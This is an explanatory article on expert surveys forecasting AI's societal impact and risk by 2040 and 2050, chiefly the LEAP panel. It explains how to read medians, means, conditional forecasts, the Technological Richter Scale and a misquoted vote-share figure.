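# How transformative and how risky experts expect AI to be over the next two decades, and how to read their forecasts

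## The surveys and the terms they use

In an expert forecast survey, researchers ask people who know a field to estimate the probability of an event by some date, the future size of a quantity, or the year a milestone will arrive. Unlike answers to most opinion polls, these forecasts can turn out right or wrong, provided the question defines the outcome precisely. Researchers have run such surveys on artificial intelligence (AI) for more than a decade, at first mostly among computer scientists and more recently also among economists, policy specialists and forecasters with proven track records.

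In spring 2026, the experts on one such survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), thought AI's effect on society by 2040 would most likely resemble that of electricity. On average, they gave a 35% chance to an impact of that size and another 35% to a greater one, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the experts' median estimate of the chance that, by 2050, AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period was 1% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 5% if it is rapid.

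Governments ask for forecasts like these because rules, power stations and school curricula take years to change, so they have to make decisions before anyone can measure the AI of 2040. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced LEAP in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They observe that policymakers routinely turn to experts when a technology is new and uncertainty is high, and they set out to recruit the people a policymaker would be most inclined to consult.

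Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) argue in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that AI researchers are well placed to guess where their field is going because they have watched it develop. But they add that these researchers are not experts in forecasting and may know little about the non-technical forces that shape the outcome. Given such limits, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND recommend in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that governments use AI forecasts as defence planners use contingencies, to identify futures that are plausible and consequential enough to prepare for without waiting for agreement on the exact odds.

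### The main surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has worked on the longest series of surveys, with rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated almost all of the 2016 questions, and both rounds went to researchers with recent papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. For 2023, Grace and colleagues expanded the survey to six publication venues and collected answers from 2,778 researchers, about four times as many as in 2022.

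The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of very high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. They forecast long-term threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and the organisers rewarded persuasive argument as well as accuracy. The outcomes of some questions are now known, so those forecasts can be checked, which is rare in this field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with what happened.

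LEAP began in June 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to run it for at least three years. About once a month, the same panel answers a new set of questions in a round called a "wave". From the second year, the institute repeats old questions so it can track how individuals change their minds. A one-off survey can't do that, and a repeated survey can't do it well if different people answer each time. Wave 10 ran in June and July 2026.

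In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk, from false information to dangerous capabilities, over the following five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings with reasons, read the other participants' anonymous answers, and then may revise their own. This survey had three rounds. Anonymity is meant to stop people deferring to famous names, and repetition clears up disagreements that came only from reading a definition differently. However, the experts' ratings are no longer independent by the third round, and the case for averaging a crowd's guesses usually assumes that they are.

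### How LEAP works

Over the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey. Murphy and colleagues sort them into 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. Many are prominent. Of the computer scientists, 41 are professors, and 20 of the industry employees work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. A dozen panellists have appeared on *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. Fewer than 339 experts completed any one wave, and the number who finished fell by 23% between the first and the second.

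Two other groups answer the same questions. Most of the 60 superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The roughly 1,400 members of the US public are mainly people who had stayed in demanding research studies before, and their answers are weighted to match the national population.

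| Group | People, waves 1–3 | Pay per survey | Median time per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | $166.67 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | $83.33 | 90 minutes |
| US public | about 1,400 | $8 | 29 minutes |

The superforecasters earn half as much as the experts but spend twice as long on the questions. A typical wave has five or six questions, so even the experts spend several minutes on each, with background data to consult.

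On top of the flat fee, LEAP pays prizes for accuracy, which it measures with proper scoring rules. Under these rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance and reports 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she reports 10% to sound level-headed, it worsens to 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25, and it worsens by the same amount if she reports 50%. In general, with a true belief of *p* and a report of *q*, the expected score exceeds its minimum by (*q* − *p*)².

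Forecasters can be paid for accuracy only once the answer is known. LEAP fixes in advance how it will settle, or "resolve", each question, but no rule can settle a claim about 2050 soon. Murphy and colleagues therefore mix near and distant dates, and intend to check whether the people who do well on the near ones hold different views about the distant ones. It is not yet known whether skill at near-term forecasting carries over to distant dates, and much of the panel's eventual value depends on whether it does.

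Panellists also write down their reasons. The first three waves produced 1.7 million words of these rationales, more than 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters. Human and AI judges award prizes for the best ones, using criteria kept secret so that panellists can't tailor their rationales to them. The rationales are useful mainly because two people can give the same number for different reasons, or different numbers while agreeing on most of the reasoning. On AI catastrophes, for instance, the Forecasting Research Institute found that optimists and pessimists in LEAP alike wrote that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about, among other things, whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a very large one could happen.

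### The kinds of question

The simplest kind of question asks for the probability that something will happen, for example that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. A panellist answers with one number between 0 and 100%. A variant, which LEAP uses for its scale of AI's impact on society, offers several mutually exclusive outcomes and asks the panellist to divide 100% among them.

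When LEAP asks about a quantity, it usually asks for quantiles, because a single number doesn't show how uncertain a forecaster is. Two forecasters might both expect growth of 5%, one confident that it will be within half a point of that and the other unsurprised by zero or 12%. A quantile is a value with a stated share of the probability below it. A forecaster thinks the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below her 25th percentile, an even chance of falling below her 50th, and a one-in-four chance of exceeding her 75th. Murphy and colleagues report that when LEAP asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the middle answers for these three percentiles were 9%, 18% and 28%. Someone with exactly those views thinks the true figure has an even chance of falling between 9% and 28%.

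Quantiles far from the median show which outcomes a forecaster considers unlikely but plausible. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers wave 10, the median expert expects the advanced economies to grow 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and sees a one-in-ten chance of at least 10% growth. A finance ministry might care more about that one-in-ten chance than about the 5% forecast.

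Both growth figures are conditional forecasts, meaning they assume that something else happens first. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, contrasts the ordinary question of whether the Democrats will win the next election with the conditional question of how a win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts, because an official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a given policy would change that chance.

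Conditional forecasts are easy to misquote, usually by dropping the condition. LEAP's spring 2026 wave asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the non-physical work of every desk-bound occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100 and, *if* that happens, named 2050 as the year by which it would be 50% likely. A forecaster who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, not 50%.

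The catastrophe figures of 1% and 5% need the same care, because each assumes a particular speed of progress and neither is the panel's overall estimate. Calculating that estimate would require the probability of each speed and the catastrophe figure for progress between slow and rapid. The gap between the two figures also doesn't measure how much risk rapid progress would itself cause. A world in which AI advances quickly may also have fiercer competition between states or looser regulation, and these would account for some of the extra risk. The Forecasting Research Institute says only that its scenarios "partially identify" the added risk, which seems right.

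Human panels may also stay useful longest for conditional questions. Alexander reports that AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and he lists conditional forecasts first among the things these systems have not yet shown they can do.

### Summarising a panel

To make hundreds of answers readable, a survey has to reduce them to one or two figures, and the choice of figure can change the message a good deal. For example, five people on an invented panel might estimate the chance of some disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%.

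The median, here 5%, is the middle answer when all are put in order, with as many people above it as below. It doesn't change if the most worried member goes from 60% to 95%. Murphy and colleagues note that a simple median also tends to do quite well as a forecast, and LEAP reports it for most questions. "The median expert" is shorthand for this middle answer, but it refers to a different person on each question, not to one individual who holds all the median views.

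The mean is (1 + 2 + 5 + 20 + 60) / 5 = 17.6%. No one on the panel gave an answer very close to that, and the 60% answer alone contributes 12 of the 17.6 points. That is a defect if the fifth member is a crank, but less clearly one if she might be right. A reader who trusts all five equally should put the chance at 17.6%, because the mean reflects how high the minority's estimates are, which the median ignores.

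The median and mean answers to a survey question can differ widely, and a newspaper could accurately report either. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered one wording of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

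The most common answer, or mode, doesn't help with the invented panel, where no two people agree, but it is useful when people choose from a short list. On LEAP's impact scale, it shows which level the largest number of panellists think likeliest, though that number may be a bare majority or less. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, of the experts who answered both the first and eighth waves, 53% gave their highest probability in the eighth to the level of electricity. For the scale as a whole, LEAP publishes means, because the mean probabilities for the levels add up to 100% and the medians may not.

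The interquartile range covers the middle half of the answers, from the 25th percentile to the 75th. For the five panellists it runs from 2% to 20%, a tenfold range, so the 5% median does not represent a consensus. It also leaves out the panellist who answered 60%, and on questions about disasters, readers often most want to hear from the people with extreme answers. The range measures how much the panellists differ from one another, not how sure any of them is.

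Before comparing two surveys, it helps to check whether each one reports means or medians. The risk probabilities in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study are panel means, whereas LEAP's headline risk figures are medians. If the five invented panellists had sat on both panels, the Delphi study would have reported 17.6% and LEAP 5%, and a careless reader would have concluded that one panel was more than three times as worried as the other.

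## What the questions ask about impact and progress

LEAP's broadest question is how much AI will have changed society by the end of 2040. Panellists answer on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver introduced in his book *On the Edge* (2024) to rank inventions by how much they matter. The full scale has ten levels, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. LEAP gives panellists only levels 5 to 10, with shortened descriptions. It leaves out the lowest four: half-formed ideas (level 1), small improvements shared only within a family (level 2), patents and prototypes (level 3), and inventions that somebody pays for (level 4).

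| Level | LEAP's description | LEAP's examples | Other examples from Silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month: sells well and matters in its category | a leading brand of windshield wipers | Cool Ranch Doritos |
| 6 | Technology of the year: disrupts its field, with some ripples beyond it | VCR | Post-it notes |
| 7 | Technology of the decade: measurably affects daily life | credit cards, social media | blockchain |
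| 8 | Technology of the century: disrupts society broadly | electricity, automobiles | the internet |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium: alters the course of human history | agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution | fire, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | Epoch-defining event that alters the fate of the planet | the rise of humans | AI taking over humanity's dominant position |

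The difference between the two sets of examples may matter at the top of the scale. Silver says that AI taking control from humans would be a 10. In the LEAP version, which Murphy and colleagues reprint, the only example of a 10 is the rise of humans. A panellist who hasn't read Silver's book has to decide whether an AI takeover, or human extinction, belongs at that level.

### What "roughly logarithmic" means

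On a logarithmic scale, each step up multiplies the quantity instead of adding to it. Silver borrows two features from earthquakes: a magnitude 7 is ten times as powerful as a 6, and sixes are about ten times as common as sevens. But even for earthquakes, the size of a step depends on what is measured, since one magnitude means ten times the recorded shaking but roughly 32 times the energy released. Seismologists have instruments to measure both, but no instrument measures impact on society, and LEAP tells its panellists only that the scale is "roughly logarithmic".

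The scale puts the levels in order and makes the gap between 8 and 9 much bigger than the gap between 7 and 8, but it doesn't specify how much bigger, or what is being measured (lives saved, wealth, hours of the day spent differently). The numbers in the levels' names describe rarity. A technology of the century should come along a tenth as often as a technology of the decade, but it doesn't necessarily matter ten times as much. The examples also don't match the frequencies in the names. The printing press, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons are all at level 9, and all three arrived within the last six centuries.

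Expected impact depends heavily on the missing multiplier. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to level 8, 40% to level 9 and 10% to level 10, for an average level of 8.6. If electricity, at level 8, has an impact of 1 and each level has ten times the impact of the one below, her expected impact is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5 electricities. The 10% chance of a level 10 event contributes 10 of them. If each level has only three times the impact of the one below, her expected impact is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.6 electricities, and that 10% chance contributes about a third of the total.

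The Forecasting Research Institute averages the levels as though they were evenly spaced when it reports how far the panel has moved since 2025. The average is a rough guide to which way opinion is moving, but we can't convert a rise of a fifth of a level into how much more AI will matter.

### Problems with the impact question

LEAP asks for AI's "net impact" on society without asking whether that impact is good. Silver presumably means the size of the change in either direction, since the scale has no negative levels and he counts nuclear weapons as a 9. But "net" usually means benefits minus harms, so a panellist who expects AI both to cure many diseases and to start a large war might fairly call the net impact small. Silver covers good and bad outcomes in a separate chart. At level 10 he splits the odds evenly between a very good outcome and a very bad one, while thezvi thinks the bad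 one is more likely.

In spring 2026, LEAP asked whether AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive. The answers can't be matched directly to the impact scale, because they concern one country and a later date. Each panellist also gave one answer covering all levels of impact, so they couldn't say, for example, that level 7 would be good but level 10 would be bad.

Panellists also cannot answer that AI will come to nothing, since the lowest option is level 5. This probably has little effect on the answers, because level 5 is only the impact of a leading brand of windshield wipers, and even firm sceptics about AI's future can grant that AI sells. When GPT-4 was still the standard of comparison, thezvi already thought that an 8 was certain even if the models never improved much. The format may have a milder effect, which is to draw unsure people towards 7 and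 8 because they are in the middle of the list.

The examples are open to dispute. Silver puts credit cards at the low end of level 7 and social media at the high end, which thezvi thinks underrates credit cards. He objects more strongly to Silver's placing blockchain in the 7s, above the microwave oven. In a poll of his readers, blockchain lost badly to various level 6 inventions. In another round, electricity easily beat automobiles and the internet, which are also at level 8. These results are good evidence that people who use the scale disagree about what belongs where, though an online poll is weak evidence of how important the inventions are. LEAP's own additions don't help much, because the Industrial Revolution was a bundle of inventions and social changes spread over generations, and the rise of humans wasn't a technology.

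Timing is a more serious problem, and better examples wouldn't fix it. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, and twenty years later most American homes still had no electricity. A panellist who compares AI in 2040 with everything electricity has done since 1882 sets a much higher bar than one who compares it with electricity at a similar age. It is also unclear whether AI's impact has to be felt by 2040 or only be on its way. thezvi takes the second view. He concedes that AI had not yet mattered as much as the inventions at level 7, but scores it above them because he thinks the rest of its impact is inevitable. Another reader with the same expectations could count only the effects that have already arrived and give a lower level.

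People also disagree about whether the levels are separate possibilities. thezvi finds it hard to imagine AI reaching level 9 without reaching 10 soon afterwards, since such an AI would probably help build something smarter than humans. LEAP's experts evidently can imagine it, since on average they give more weight to 9 than to 10. The scale reveals a disagreement about how AI development works that a question about taxi rides, for example, would have missed.

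Murphy and colleagues tell panellists that they will never resolve the impact question because it is "inherently subjective". So nobody can win an accuracy prize on it, and a panellist who exaggerates to make a point faces no penalty. They open their paper by criticising public debates about AI for rarely producing precise, falsifiable forecasts, but they deliberately include this question even though it doesn't meet that standard.

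There are still decent reasons to ask the question. Most of LEAP's other questions are narrow because someone has to be able to settle them. A panel could forecast AI's electricity use perfectly without helping a minister decide whether to prepare for another internet or another Industrial Revolution. The minister will form a view on that with or without a survey, and a scale with examples is better than a string of adjectives. The scale can also clarify what people are arguing about. For example, thezvi complains that most of the respectable arguments that AI will turn out fine are really arguments that it will never get past level 8. He would like people to say so openly, since some of them might then agree that a 9 or a 10 would be alarming.

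Asking the same panellists repeatedly also helps. Even if one panellist's level 8 is another's level 7, a change in each person's answer can still show whether their forecast has risen or fallen. This works only if each panellist interprets the levels the same way each time, and a year of living with better AI may change their interpretation.

### Other yardsticks for a large impact

Much writing on the long-run effects of AI uses the term "transformative AI", which usually means AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. LEAP's scale lists both revolutions as examples of level 9, so transformative AI corresponds to level 9 or above. The 35% chance that experts gave in spring 2026 to an impact greater than electricity's is therefore also a rough forecast of transformative AI by 2040. The term is easier to use in an argument than the scale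 because it has one threshold instead of six levels, but it is no easier to judge whether AI has reached that threshold. Agriculture took thousands of years to spread, and historians could disagree about whether AI had changed the world of 2040 by a comparable amount.

A definition based on economic growth avoids that dispute, because statistical agencies publish growth figures. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such definitions. Erdil and Besiroglu use "explosive growth" for rates significantly higher than recent historical trends, and give it roughly even odds by 2100 if someone builds AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. Trammell and Korinek discuss models in which AI automates research as well as production, so that new ideas and new capital each help produce more of the other and growth keeps accelerating. The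 US economy has lately grown by about 2.4% a year, which doubles it in 29 years. In another of Korinek's models, productivity grows by more than 18% a year, which doubles output per worker in just over four years.

"Significantly higher" needs a number before it can settle a bet, but that is easy to supply. The harder problem is that growth figures can miss changes that almost anyone would call enormous. Nuclear weapons are a 9 on Silver's list, but their effect would be hard to find in a chart of national income. In Korinek's 18% model, wages collapse unless governments redistribute the gains, so the economy could pass any growth test while most people became poorer. One economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues wrote that if AI progressed rapidly, humanity might lose control of it, with most of civilisation destroyed and growth reduced to 0. A growth forecast would record that catastrophe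 as a stagnant economy, even though it belongs at or near the top of the impact scale.

Very capable AI may also arrive without exceptionally fast economic growth. If AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist in the same survey expects US growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. That world would not count as transformed under a definition based on growth, but it very likely would under one based on what machines can do, such as LEAP's for AGI.

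### The three progress scenarios

LEAP asks about capability directly by giving panellists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Each is about a page long and covers research, software, the arts, travel bookings, driving and robots. Murphy and colleagues reprint them in full, but a few of the markers show how much the scenarios differ.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
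|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI handles about half of those that take an experienced person 8 hours | AI handles almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Scientific research | Good literature reviews, but breakthroughs still come from human-run labs | Automated labs with human assistants make rapid improvements, such as better solar cells | AI researchers do years of work in days, weeks or months |
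| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely it is used. A capability counts as soon as one AI system has it, even if nobody uses it, provided the computing costs no more than a human professional's pay for the same time and the results are about as reliable as a professional's. In the rapid scenario, AI could outdo every paralegal while law firms employed as many paralegals as before, because regulators forbade replacing them, clients disliked the idea, or the firms hadn't yet reorganised their work. A headline that reports "rapid progress" as "rapid job losses" therefore misstates what the panellists forecast.

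Panellists choose the scenario that best matches the world overall, because AI may advance faster in some areas than in others. Software might match the rapid scenario while household robots still match the slow one. "Slow" also covers any progress slower than the slow scenario. Murphy and colleagues describe that scenario as a plateau close to current levels, but opinions differ on how close. In 2025, some people thought AI had already reached it, while one critic gave AI less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of reaching it by the end of 2030, partly because of the household robots it describes. A vote for "slow" can therefore mean that AI hardly advanced after 2025 or that it advanced a good deal.

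### A share of votes is not a probability

In summer 2025, LEAP asked its panel to forecast what percentage of panellists would choose each of these scenarios in December 2030, when the institute will ask them which one best matches the progress of AI to date. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, leaving 49% for moderate. When Murphy and colleagues published the results in November 2025, they reported the 23% as the chance of a rapid scenario rather than the expected share of panellists choosing it.

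The share of the panel's votes that a forecaster predicts for "rapid" progress can differ from her probability that progress will be rapid. Suppose Ann is 60% sure that progress will be rapid, and she thinks the panel will recognize rapid progress if it happens. She expects "rapid" to get 95% of the votes if progress is rapid and 5% if it isn't. Her expected share is then 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 5 = 59%, which is close to her 60%. But she expects a landslide one way or the other, so if she takes the question to be about the most likely result, she will answer 95%.

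Ben is also 60% sure of rapid progress, but he thinks most panellists will vote "moderate" whatever happens, because they won't vote "rapid" without the plumbing robots. He expects "rapid" to get 10% of the votes if progress is rapid and none if it isn't, so his answer is 0.6 × 10% = 6%. The same belief about AI has now led to answers of 59%, 95% and 6%.

It is just as hard to infer the probability someone gives to rapid progress from their answer. An answer of 23% could come from someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects a unanimous vote either way, or from someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will vote "rapid". The winner among three options needs at least a third of the vote, so the second person gives "rapid" no chance of winning the poll.

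The only sound way to read an expected share as a probability is as the chance that a panellist picked at random in December 2030 will choose "rapid". This equals the chance of rapid progress if every panellist is certain to recognise the right scenario. Otherwise, the two are equal only by coincidence.

Elections are a more familiar example. If pollsters expect a candidate to win 55% of a two-way vote, with a typical error of 4 points, she has about an 89% chance of winning, and people who follow politics wouldn't report the 55% as her chance of victory. *Projecting Confidence* (2021) found that voters shown a probability of winning judged how close a race was, and whether their own vote mattered, differently from voters shown a vote share.

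Two outside readers raised the problem within two weeks of publication, and the institute had corrected the paper by early December 2025. In the new version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Copies with the old sentence still circulate, so people will probably keep citing the "23% chance".

One of the two critics argued that rewording the paper can't fully fix the figure, because nobody knows which question the panellists thought they were answering. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end that the answer should be a share of votes. At least one superforecaster admitted giving an ordinary probability instead. If the paper itself could confuse a share of votes with a probability, many panellists probably did too, and the 23% average then combines answers to different questions.

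The researchers reasonably defended the design on the grounds that they want to score panellists for accuracy, and they can't score a forecast of "rapid progress" until someone decides whether it happened. A vote of the panel is one way to decide. They also noted, correctly, that the paper's main findings rest on many other questions. But LEAP didn't need to ask for a vote share to score forecasts. It could have asked for the probability that "rapid" will get the most votes, and used the same 2030 poll to score the answers.

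Karger and colleagues did something close to this between October 2025 and February 2026. They reused the three scenarios and asked for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each one the best match in 2030. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario 14.0%, AI industry and policy staff gave it 16.1%, and superforecasters gave it 12.6%. All three averages are well below 23%, but the respondents and months also differ, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

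Someone who gives rapid progress a 15% chance, and expects "rapid" to get 70% of the votes if it happens and 15% if it doesn't, should forecast a vote share of 0.15 × 70 + 0.85 × 15, or about 23%. On those assumptions the two surveys don't conflict, and the lower figure is the one to quote as a probability. In its spring 2026 question about AGI, LEAP asked for a probability directly.

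## How large an impact experts expect by 2040

When LEAP's panel first answered the impact question in summer 2025, experts on average gave a 63% chance that by the end of 2040 AI will matter at least as much as electricity, and a 32% chance that it will matter at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. Murphy and colleagues report that the US public gave 43% and 22%, and that superforecasters fell in between. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026, experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

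| Group and date | Level 7 or below | Level 8 | Level 9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public, summer 2025 | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Experts, summer 2025 | 37% | 31% | 32% |
| Experts, spring 2026 | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 34.5% | 34% | 31.5% |

Few experts expect AI to fade away. In 2025 they gave 16% to level 6 (the VCR) or below and 21% to level 7 (credit cards and social media).

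The public expects AI to have less impact than experts do, but apparently not because it expects weaker AI. In the same 2025 wave, members of the public forecast that 26% of the panel would vote for the rapid progress scenario in 2030. Experts forecast 23% and superforecasters 14%. Expecting rapid progress and a small impact can be consistent, because someone may think very capable AI will change society little. Many people may not have compared their answers to the two long questions, but Murphy and colleagues found no sign that low effort explains the public's forecasts in general. Members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies expected neither more nor less progress than those who had forecast badly.

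### Three routes to "a technology of the century"

The usual summary of these results is that experts expect AI to be a technology of the century. Murphy and colleagues attribute this view to "the median expert" in their main text and say in an appendix that experts "modally expect" it. The 2026 figures support the summary whether it refers to the mode, the median or the mean.

On average, experts give level 8 the highest probability, at 35%. Levels 9 and 10 each get less, and levels 5, 6 and 7 share the remaining 30%.

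The median of the distribution falls within level 8, because levels 7 and below have a combined probability of 30% and adding level 8 brings the total to 65%.

The mean level is between 7.56 and 8.16, which rounds to 8 either way. The top three levels contribute 0.35 × 8 + 0.24 × 9 + 0.11 × 10 = 6.06, and the other 30% adds 1.5 if it is all on level 5 and 2.1 if it is all on level 7. For the experts who answered in both years, the institute reports a mean of 8.06.

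The most common level, the median and the mean agree because the experts put similar amounts of probability on either side of level 8. If they had instead given 40% to level 7, 15% each to levels 8 and 9, and 30% to level 10, the most common level would be 7, the median 8 and the mean 8.35.

All three summaries describe the averaged distribution, which may not match any one expert's view. In 2026, nearly half of the experts who answered in both years thought a level other than 8 was most likely. It would also be accurate to say that experts put the odds at almost two to one against AI matching the impact of agriculture or the Industrial Revolution by 2040.

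### How much weight the top of the scale carries

If the levels differ greatly in size, most of the expected impact may come from levels other than "technology of the century", a label that might reasonably lead a minister to prepare for another electricity. The table below shows each level's share of the expected impact if each level has three times, or ten times, the impact of the one below. It uses the experts' 2026 averages and places the bottom 30% entirely on level 7. The table is only an illustration, because neither Silver nor LEAP specifies the factor between levels.

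| Level | Experts' probability | Share of expected impact, factor of three | Share of expected impact, factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | 30% | 5% | under 1% |
| 8 | 35% | 16% | 3% |
| 9 | 24% | 33% | 17% |
| 10 | 11% | 46% | 80% |

If each level on the scale represents ten times the impact of the one below, the expected impact is a little under 14 times that of electricity. About 80% of it comes from level 10, which the experts give an 11% chance. If the factor is three instead of ten, level 10 contributes a little under half. Its share passes half when the factor is about 3.4.

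Small disagreements about level 10 therefore matter more than they seem to. The institute calls the superforecasters' distribution "near-identical" to the experts', and the percentages are close. But with a factor of ten, the experts' expected impact is almost a quarter higher, nearly all because they gave level 10 a probability of 11% instead of 8.5%.

This calculation is too uncertain to rely on heavily. It depends mostly on a small probability of something that has no close precedent, on a question that nobody will ever settle. Some panellists may put a few per cent on level 10 because the survey offers it as an option, and with a factor of ten even 5% adds five electricities to a forecaster's total. The sum also doesn't distinguish a catastrophe from an age of plenty. It supports only the modest conclusion that level 10 deserves its own contingency plan, even though few experts think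 it the most likely outcome.

Some heads of AI companies treat something like level 10 as the main forecast. Murphy and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, saying in August 2025 that AI will be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution". The Industrial Revolution is an example of level 9, so on a scale where each level is ten times the one before, he was describing level 10. He didn't say this would happen by 2040, but he expected AGI within five to ten years.

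### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The best evidence that people changed their minds comes from those who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters. The institute calculated each person's average level in each year and compared the two.

| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
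| US public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters ended slightly above where the experts had started, and the gap between the two groups halved. The public hardly moved, so its gap with the experts grew. The share of these experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice was level 7 in 2025 (38%) and level 8 in 2026 (43%).

The same people answered each time, so the rise can't be explained by newcomers with higher expectations. But people who stay on a panel for nine months may not be typical of everyone who joined, and those who left might have changed their expectations differently.

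The institute also reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more. The 74% figure doesn't show that forecasts were stable, because one level is a large difference on this scale, equal to the gap between social media and electricity. A panellist whose average rose from 7.5 to 8.4 counts among the 74%. The larger moves nearly cancelled out. If the large rises and falls were similar in size, the 4-percentage-point surplus of rises would lift the average by less than a tenth of a level, and most of the increase must have come from many small upward revisions.

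Different shifts in probability can raise the mean by the same amount. An expert's average rises by 0.2 if she moves 20 percentage points from level 7 to level 8, or if she moves 10 points from level 8 to level 10. If each level has ten times the impact of the one below, the first revision raises her expected impact by 0.18 times the impact of electricity, and the second raises it by 9.9 times. The full-panel averages suggest that experts made both kinds of revision. Between the two years, their probability for levels 5 to 7 fell by 7 points, while level 8 gained 4 points and the levels above it gained 3.

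If the panel's experts use evidence well, the rise in their answers shouldn't let us predict another rise next year. An expert who expects to answer 8.3 next spring already has a reason to answer 8.3 today. A single rise is compatible with good forecasting, because the news may have been more dramatic than anyone could have expected, but a long run of rises would suggest that the panel reacts too slowly.

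Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in September 2026 and hundreds of other open problems by October. Todd, a LEAP panellist, had given only a 7% chance of a Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2027. The panel answered in the spring, before these results. How much they should raise a forecast of AI's impact on society depends on how readily better AI leads to social change, which is where the panellists' written reasons differ most.

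### Why some expect more and others less

Murphy and colleagues published reasons that panellists gave in the summer of 2025. They quote typical arguments for high and low answers but don't count how many panellists made each one, so readers can't tell how common each argument was.

Panellists disagreed partly about how large AI's impact already was. Most of those with high forecasts thought AI had already passed levels 5 and 6. Many put it at level 7, pointing to its use in medical imaging and software. Some argued for level 8 in rich countries, because AI was affecting geopolitics, energy planning, education and biomedical research. Panellists with low forecasts tended to place AI in 2025 at level 5 or 6. Two people could therefore expect the same amount of further change by 2040 and still give forecasts a level or two apart.

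The most ambitious argument for a high level is that AI adds to intelligence, which people have used to invent everything else on the scale. Unlike electricity, AI may improve itself, and one expert wrote that its improvement would then speed up further. Another expert compared AI with the printing press, which gave ordinary people information, and the Industrial Revolution, which greatly increased material output. That expert still gave level 8 the highest probability, and regarded level 9 as possible if progress kept up its pace.

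Sceptics reply that growth of this kind doesn't last. One pointed out that bacteria multiply exponentially only for a while before their numbers level off in an S-shaped curve, and argued that level 10 in particular would need exponential growth to continue. This is a good reason to distrust a trend line extended to 2040, but a weaker reason to expect a low level, because AI's abilities could stop growing at a point so far above the human level that the top of the scale is still possible.

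Another sceptical panellist saw current AI as an extension of the internet, a sort of super-search that lets people query their cultural heritage in more powerful ways. That description was defensible in 2025, but it fits much less well now that AI has solved hundreds of problems whose answers nobody had known.

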